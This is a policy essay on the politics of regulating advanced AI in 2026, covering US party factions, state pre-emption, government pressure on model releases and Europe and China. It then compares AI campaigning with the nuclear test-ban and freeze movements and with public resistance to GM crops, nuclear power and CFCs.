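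Rivalry with China gives political leaders a reason to resist limits on AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should not "smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess without acting on AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A legislator who opposes a slowdown can therefore claim to represent the public as plausibly as one who supports it.

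Donors' influence is the hardest to measure because they mostly give to politicians who already agree with them. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that neither party was willing to use voters' distrust of AI companies before the midterms. Fear of the industry's super PACs could explain that, but so could uncertainty about what to propose.

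### The camps in Washington

Gage's guide to AI politics sorts American activists, donors and politicians into six factions. Among elected leaders and their advisers, the main differences in late 2026 were these:

| Camp | Prominent figures | Main reasons | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Donald Trump, David Sacks, Mike Johnson | Beating China, economic growth | Little or no new regulation |
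| Republican critics | Josh Hawley | Distrust of big technology companies, harm to workers and children | Government testing, legal liability |
| Bipartisan negotiators | John Thune and Amy Klobuchar; Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Catastrophic risk, consistent national rules | Testing, audits and reporting |
| Mainstream Democrats | Chris Van Hollen, John Hickenlooper, Ruben Gallego | Security, living costs, accountability | Independent evaluation, new committees |
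| Left critics | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Job losses, billionaires' power, loss of control | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |

Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspects that the leading companies want regulation to shut out competitors. He argues that if they really think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without a law. This is a fair challenge to a company that has done nothing. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, so its reluctance to go first does not prove that its warnings are insincere.

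Hawley and Sanders disagree about most things, but both distrust the AI companies. Hawley presents AI as a threat to working people and families, and he has held hearings with parents whose children died after using chatbots. Sanders starts from a concern about economic power. In October 2025 his staff on a Senate committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. They had asked ChatGPT which jobs were at risk, so the estimate deserves little weight. By late 2026 he had also made loss of control over AI a central concern. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that he declared AI a national emergency.

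Proposals in Congress differ widely in how strict they are. Under the bill that Sanders and Casar announced, violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Basu considered any broad agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable before early 2029, whoever won Congress, but thought narrow measures had a chance.

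Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails on AI after the election, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). Van Hollen was challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, and Hickenlooper asked both men for a "day-one plan" on AI. Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied by proposing mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create. His proposal is close to the mandatory standards that most voters prefer to a ban.

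### The fight over pre-emption

Members of both parties have resisted federal pre-emption of state AI laws, even when Trump wanted it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has a strong legal point, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Pre-emption has to rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress.

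In June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

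The case for such a bargain is that a company can't easily build one model to satisfy fifty different laws, and that a federal auditor could examine models more closely than most states could. The bargain is bad if the audits are weak, because states could not step in for three years, and AI may change enormously in that time. California and New York already had laws on the most advanced models, so supporters of a safer course would be giving up existing rules for federal ones they might not get.

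### Does the US government already license AI models?

While Congress argued, the executive branch acted without a new law. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models before release, and it explicitly rejects any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

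Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that this amounts to licensing in practice. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can sell a product. A company that has seen the government pull a competitor's model from the market will probably want official approval before releasing its own, even if no law requires it.

The comparison with licensing has limits. A normal licensing law states what an applicant must show, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. Here companies have had to guess these things, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. One forced withdrawal also does not show that the government will treat other models the same way.

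The episode shows that the US government can quickly stop a leading company from offering a model. Nobody outside the government can judge whether this made anyone safer, because the government has not published a standard that the models failed. A president could also use the same power to punish a company he dislikes, or stop using it at any time, so a safer course that depends on this power would be far less secure than one written into law.

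It also doesn't fit well with what Trump says in public. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) quotes him as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". One explanation is that his officials disagree with him. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays reports of a quiet split in the administration over whether to rein in AI.

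### Britain, the EU and China

British ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later they had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. They also hoped that AI would raise economic growth, which Teneo describes as a core part of the government's plans. Voters played little part in the delay, since most wanted stronger laws.

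Unlike Britain, the EU passed its law, but it then came under pressure to loosen it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into other regulated products. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies and the US government had also complained about the EU's digital rules. The delay would not affect the act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk and had applied since August 2025.

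Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. American opponents of regulation still often describe China as a country without limits on AI, and Trump wrote in September that President Xi had announced China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. The Chinese rules exist largely to control what chatbots say about politics, so they are weak evidence of how China would handle a loss of control over AI. But they show that Chinese leaders are willing to make AI companies wait for approval when they see a threat to their own authority.

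### What the industry spends on lobbying

Companies also lobby officials between elections, and in the US they must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. MIT Technology Review calculated from these reports that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including advertising, privacy and children's safety in Meta's case, so they don't show how much was spent on lobbying about AI.

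Technology companies declared spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published this total in October 2025, using figures from the EU's transparency register. It covers lobbying on all digital policy, not only AI.

Spending is a poor measure of influence, and documents can reveal more. In 2023 *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. The final act did not treat them that way, though it placed other duties on their developers. Other companies made the same argument, so the paper is evidence of what OpenAI wanted but doesn't show that OpenAI changed the law. AI companies also lobby for different things,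 which makes "the industry" a less useful category for AI than for tobacco. Anthropic, for example, has supported some binding rules that other developers opposed.

### Why had AI not divided the parties?

Until recently, party leaders mostly said little about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested one possible reason, that politicians gain little by raising it. Their experiment in October and early November 2024 included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read no statement, and the others read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and jobs. The optimistic statement promised growth and support for the technology, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

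Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with people who read nothing:

| | Read nothing | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | – | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
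| Willing to sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements changed what people wanted but did not make them more willing to act. They also tended to weaken people's existing views. For example, optimists who read the pessimistic statement worried more about jobs, and pessimists who read the optimistic one worried less. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party looking for an issue to rally its supporters would gain little from AI and might do best to wait.

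That is a reasonable explanation for politicians' silence in 2024, but the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, overstates the findings. The pessimistic statement, which a campaigner for tighter rules would use, did not reduce people's willingness to sign. The effects on policy views had also disappeared when 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later. Above all, the politician was invented and had no party, so the experiment cannot show what happens when Republicans hear Trump call the danger a hoax and Democrats hear their own leaders call it urgent.

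### Will AI split along party lines?

The history of opinion on climate change is the main reason to expect the parties to split over AI. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did, as the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed. Republican belief fell even though the evidence for warming had grown stronger. The parties' leaders had moved apart in the meantime, and their voters followed.

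Republican leaders may not have been the main cause of Republican voters' doubts about climate change. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found that prominent Democrats appeared in climate stories more often than Republican sceptics did. Republican voters' doubts grew after this coverage, which suggests a backlash against Democratic leaders. If so, a party can turn its opponents' voters against a cause by becoming its most prominent supporter.

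Both kinds of cue now exist for AI. Trump has publicly grouped fears of an AI takeover with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and he accuses Democrats of stirring up those fears. Democrats were slow to claim the issue, and *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) found their leaders still reluctant on 10 September. By the end of October they were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the 2028 presidential race, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Hickenlooper's letter says a new Senate committee on AI could help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats already had a significant advantage on the issue.

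An advantage like that helps win elections but may hurt efforts to pass laws. A Democratic bill needs Republican votes, and Republican senators will find it harder to vote for it if AI safety becomes a Democratic cause.

Republican voters had not followed Trump by the autumn. In AP-NORC's late-September poll, taken after he called the danger from AI a hoax, most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites polling from the same month in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres. But opinion on climate change took about a decade to divide, so two weeks is too short to show whether Republican voters will follow him.

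AI also differs from climate change in ways that could slow a partisan split. Oil companies spent years questioning the dangers of their product, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies have warned about theirs and called for restraint. Many Republicans already distrusted large technology companies. Republican voters also hear conflicting messages from their own side, because Hawley and others openly contradict Trump. On Zaller's account, this should weaken the effect of any one message.

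If AI splits the parties, they will probably disagree about regulation before they disagree about the danger. Local officials in 2022 and 2023 already disagreed more about policy than about harms, as did the public in 2026. A party can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that the other party's law would let China take the lead in AI.

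## What did movements against nuclear weapons achieve?

During the Cold War, opponents of arms control warned that American restraint would let the Soviet Union get ahead, much as opponents of AI regulation now warn about China. Even so, two mass movements helped change nuclear policy. The campaign against nuclear testing helped end the fallout from American, British and Soviet tests, though all three governments kept testing underground. The freeze campaign of the 1980s did not achieve a freeze, but it probably made Ronald Reagan's administration start arms talks sooner. Historians disagree about how much more credit the movements deserve.

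### Fallout in milk and teeth

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). One American test in the Pacific in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout (radioactive dust) reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

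Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test. Rain washed strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium, onto pastures. Cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk ended up with strontium in their bones and teeth. In St. Louis, scientists and doctors asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born there in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

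UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* says the findings of a baby tooth survey led to the test-ban treaty of 1963. The best-known figure cannot have contributed, because it describes children born in 1963, who did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. When the physician Eric Reiss told the Senate about the survey in 1963, he could only have had results for children born much earlier. But asking for teeth may have mattered as much as the results, since every family that sent one had a reason to think about what was in the milk.

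Scientists also gave the movement estimates of the harm from nuclear tests. The chemist Linus Pauling estimated that the tests up to 1958 would eventually cause serious defects in about 1 million children and 2 million deaths before or soon after birth, according to History News Network's *Children’s Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021). Edward Teller, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, replied that fallout might even be helpful. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. New groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) organised the public.

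### The test ban of 1963

Campaigners wanted an end to all nuclear tests, which many of them saw as a first step towards disarmament. President Eisenhower was already worried about America's reputation in 1954, when he told his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his officials were divided, and he did little until the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. That August he offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. The resulting pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Between then and the end of 1962, the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons.

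A complete ban failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Instruments could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

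The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad. The average amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years. But the sociologist Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of nuclear tests rose after the treaty. The treaty's main effect on weapons may have been to slow their spread to other countries by making tests more expensive, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

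Even without the protests, Kennedy would probably have sought some kind of agreement. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China from getting them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave both superpowers another reason to negotiate.

These motives do less to explain why testing had become the main subject of arms talks. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Knopf (2018) found that Eisenhower preferred his own ideas, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology, until protests at home and abroad made his administration give priority to talks on testing. In *Struggling with The Bomb*, Ford (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, credits military calculation instead. Ford argues that Eisenhower would accept a ban only once the United States could test underground,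 scientists thought they could detect cheating, and his advisers believed that an immediate halt would hurt the Soviet weapons programme more than the American one.

Both can be right, because protests may lead governments to negotiate about an issue even if they sign only what suits their military interests. Without the protests, the superpowers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere for longer, since it was cheaper than testing underground.

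The treaty also took away the movement's most persuasive argument. Parents who had joined because of the milk no longer had much reason to march, though the arms race continued. In St. Louis, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the activists turned to other environmental problems. Meyer thinks movements typically shrink when governments seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it.

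### A freeze for both sides

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes her as saying that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

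A bilateral freeze was easier to defend than a unilateral one because it would not leave the Soviet Union free to build more weapons. The historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that support averaged 72% in five polls in 1983. Many people supported it without trusting the Soviet Union. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, notes that in 1982, when as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one.

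The Reagan administration helped the campaign by alarming people. One defence official said that Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and dirt. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. On 12 June 1982 a crowd gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze. Wittner estimates it at nearly a million people, and the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* estimates it at about 750,000.

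The campaign also won most of its votes, as Wittner and the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* record:

| Date | Who voted on a freeze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Lost, 202 to 204 |
| Autumn 1982 | Voters in ten states | Won in nine |
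| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

None of these votes could have stopped a missile, because the state ballots were advisory and the House resolution only set goals for negotiators. Opponents had also added so many amendments to the resolution that both sides claimed victory. Under one amendment, the freeze would end if the two countries did not reduce their weapons within a certain time. Some members of Congress voted for both the freeze and the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile.

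For 1984, the campaign asked Congress to withhold money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. Because this measure would have had legal force, members could no longer support the freeze while voting for the MX missile, and the freeze lost supporters in Congress. The Democrats included a freeze in their platform that year, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Press coverage had already fallen, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE.

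### From protest banners to a treaty

Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, but he softened his language about nuclear war. In April 1982, a month after the freeze reached Congress, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Talks on long-range weapons opened in June. That November he claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the campaign. Knopf concludes that the administration had wanted to finish modernising its weapons before negotiating, and that the freeze made it start talks earlier. He also found that protesters had little influence on what was negotiated once talks began.

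Protesters in Western Europe have a better claim to have influenced a treaty's terms. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles there in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. As protests grew, Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union gave up all its SS-20s. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes American officials who say the administration chose this "zero option" because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The administration also wanted to answer the protesters. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told one activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

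The Soviet Union did refuse, and the American missiles arrived in late 1983. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted a similar offer, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated the missiles on both sides. European protesters had demanded this outcome, though The Nation notes that activists who had lost the fight over deployment did not recognise their part in it. The American campaign had demanded a freeze, which in 1982 would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe but left the SS-20s in place.

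### Who ended the arms race?

Wittner argues that modern arms control "resulted primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign". David Cortright of the Kroc Institute, who took part in disarmament campaigns himself, makes a similar case. He points out that Reagan moderated his language before Gorbachev took office, so Gorbachev cannot explain that change. This is good evidence about Reagan's language, but the major treaties came later.

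Ford argues almost the opposite, that Reagan got the INF Treaty by ignoring the protesters, because deploying the American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to give up its own. He says large reductions then became possible because Gorbachev's reforms eased tensions and Soviet leaders saw no point in further competition. He also notes that the United States still had about 22,000 warheads when the Cold War ended and had reduced that number to 3,750 by 2020.

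The INF Treaty fits Ford's explanation better than Wittner's. The Soviet Union rejected the zero option when the protests were near their height and accepted it after they had faded. The main change between the two decisions was in the Soviet leadership. Ford's case against Knopf is weaker. Ford shows that leaders rejected terms they thought unsafe, but protest could still have affected when they agreed to talk. Knopf has statistical support for such an effect, though international tension may have caused both the protests and the talks.

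The movement's influence is also hard to separate from the two leaders' own views. Gorbachev said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups and scientists, but he also had an ailing economy and an interest in pleasing Western audiences. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons for his own reasons. When he said in late 1983 that he might propose abolishing them all, he began with "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", which suggests he was also thinking about politics.

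Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, gives perhaps the most balanced account. In a discussion summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he said that he and his colleagues responded to the movement every day. But he did not recognise Wittner's picture of officials under siege, because the government had plenty of freedom to act and was itself trying to win over the public.

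### What did *The Day After* do?

Some people also credit a television film. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched ABC's broadcast of *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. GBH's *Forty years after 'The Day After'* (2023) interviews David Craig, who wrote in his book's subtitle that the film "Helped End the Cold War".

Surveys from the time suggest a much smaller effect. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes telephone polls of random national samples just before and just after the broadcast. William Adams, one of the researchers, found almost no change in opinion, according to EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank. Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll, probably the same one, found no change in support for the freeze. About 72% of Americans already supported it, so the film had fewer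 people left to persuade.

Other attitudes did change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on their minds after the film, and they were more likely to say that they would do something to prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not seen the film, which the researchers attribute partly to the publicity around it. Soviet negotiators also walked out of the talks on European missiles three days after the broadcast, which may have contributed to the changes.

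Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed", but he went ahead with the missile deployment. The film was also badly timed for the freeze campaign, whose proposal the Senate had set aside three weeks earlier.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Some of the conditions in which the nuclear movements grew already exist for AI. Meyer finds that mass protest over nuclear weapons usually followed a split among experts, when those losing the argument inside government turned to the public for help. Some AI researchers did much the same in September 2026, when they publicly left or criticised their companies.

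A bilateral demand may also be as useful to AI campaigners as it was to Forsberg. Many Americans want AI to slow down but fear falling behind China, and a limit that bound both countries could ease that fear. But it is hard to persuade a country to accept a freeze when it thinks it is behind. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 because it would have locked in Soviet inferiority. Reagan rejected a freeze in 1982 because he thought the Soviet Union was ahead. Campaigners would also have much less influence in China than in a democracy, a problem that Ford raises about the Soviet Union.

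The test ban should worry campaigners who plan to start with everyday harms from AI and move on to catastrophic ones. Fallout was the harm people could picture, and governments removed it without slowing the arms race. A law that protected children from chatbots could likewise fail to slow the race to build more powerful AI.

In other ways nuclear weapons were easier to campaign against. Everyone knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what they could do, whereas the worst danger from AI is still a forecast. Governments also owned the weapons, so Eisenhower could suspend American tests without passing a law or overcoming a company's right to sell its products. (A government may find it easier to restrict a company than its own armed forces, but less so once it sees AI as a military asset.)

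Compliance with an AI agreement would probably be harder to check than compliance with a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but a photograph does not show whether its computers are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would therefore be more like a ban on underground tests, which failed in 1963 because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

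Families also gave up nothing they used when nuclear tests moved underground, and their milk became less contaminated. Strict limits on AI could delay products that people want, including medical treatments, so a movement for such limits would have to persuade people to accept a loss, which the test-ban campaigners never had to do.

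## When has public pressure restrained civilian technologies?

Civilian technologies are a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, which made money for defence contractors but were never sold to consumers. AI already has paying customers, and investors expect many more. Public pressure has held back several civilian technologies that companies or governments badly wanted. In most of these cases people could switch to an alternative, and the restraint often applied in some countries but not others.

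### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by inserting or altering genes, for example to help a plant resist insects. European officials had wanted a biotechnology industry since the early 1980s. Tiberghien and Papic note that the EU began authorising GM crops in 1996, after the United States, Canada and Japan, but it had stopped by 1999.

Few Europeans had thought much about GM food before 1996. That March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but American GM soybeans arrived that same year, when people had just learned to distrust official promises about food and environmental groups were already campaigning. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has studied protests against new technologies,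 reports that opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999.

European supermarkets gave in to public pressure over genetically modified (GM) food before governments did. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, explain that customers who distrust the ingredients in own-brand food blame the retailer. Facing boycotts, many chains began labelling their own-brand GM products, then changed the recipes to avoid needing the label. By 1999 all the British chains had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands, even though EU regulators had approved the grain as safe. Retailers from six countries formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain, and shoppers mostly paid nothing extra. French-owned chains extended the policy to Spain, which grew more GM maize than any other European country.

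Nobody could sell a new GM crop in the EU without approval, so opponents in government could block new crops by withholding approval, without passing a law. The EU never formally adopted a ban, so lawyers call the halt in approvals a de facto moratorium. InforMEA records that five member states, the European Commission or both blocked the approvals. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to wait for stricter rules.

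The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 over its approval of genetically modified products. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the EU denied that it had a moratorium on approvals. In 2006 a WTO panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 until at least August 2003, and that 24 of the 27 products in dispute had suffered undue delay. It also found that the national bans in the case lacked proper risk assessments. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports that the EU had started deciding on applications again by then and called the ruling obsolete. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but the two sides soon agreed to suspend the proceedings.

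The complainants won the case, but European farmers still planted few GM crops. By 2018 the EU had about 0.1 million hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. GM crops spread quickly elsewhere while the moratorium lasted. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* puts worldwide planting at 4 million acres in 1996 and over 100 million in 2000. Europeans who cared mainly about their own food still got much of what they wanted. People who fear losing control of AI would gain less from a regional ban, because a system built elsewhere could still harm them.

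### Why nuclear power stalled in some countries

The decline of American nuclear power began before the March 1979 accident that many people blame for it, in which a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Koomey and Hultman (2011) show this in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before the accident.

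Koomey and Hultman mostly blame economics. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 3%, leaving utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates peaked at around 20% just as utilities were borrowing to finish their plants. Koomey and Hultman give less weight to the new safety rules that followed the accident, though these also raised costs and caused delays.

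Opposition may account for some of the high costs, though. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. This evidence is only suggestive, since those states may differ in other ways.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was far worse. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared 34 countries that had built nuclear plants. Before the accident, the average democracy among them added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and later almost none. The slowdown in the non-democracies was much smaller.

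Makarin and colleagues think that fossil-fuel interests exploited the public's fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These British members did not become more concerned about other safety issues, so a general concern for safety is unlikely to explain the change.

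The international comparison is weaker evidence because it counts operating reactors, not new orders. The United States had more reactors than any other country but had ordered none since 1978, so its total would have stopped growing anyway once utilities finished the last plants. Chernobyl had a clearer effect in Italy, where voters backed anti-nuclear proposals in a 1987 referendum and the last reactors closed by 1990.

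France kept building nuclear plants despite protests. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, reported that French protests were as intense as those elsewhere, but that the courts, parties and local governments gave protesters no way to influence national policy. In Germany, opponents could go to court, and judges blocked new plants until the government found a way to dispose of nuclear waste. In 1978 Austrians voted, by about one percentage point, not to switch on a completed plant. Two years later Swedes chose, by a similar margin, an option that allowed six more reactors. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

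Opponents of nuclear power in Germany also had their own party, the Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, when the Greens were threatening the government in state elections. The last German reactors closed in April 2023. Worldwide, the number of working reactors barely grew, from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

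### How chemical companies came to accept a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Environmental groups publicised the warning, many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Manufacturers switched fairly easily to other gases or pumps.

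Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and efforts to limit them stalled until British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, partly because it expected to sell the replacements, which could not compete on price while CFCs remained legal. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

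Public pressure to limit CFCs mattered most at the start, over spray cans. The Montreal Protocol owed more to scientists, officials and DuPont's change of interests. It also helped that the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. Its government estimated that limiting CFCs unilaterally would bring Americans benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancers, at a cost of about $21 billion. Few governments expect the benefits of limiting AI to exceed the costs by so much.

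### Experiments that scientists postponed or abandoned

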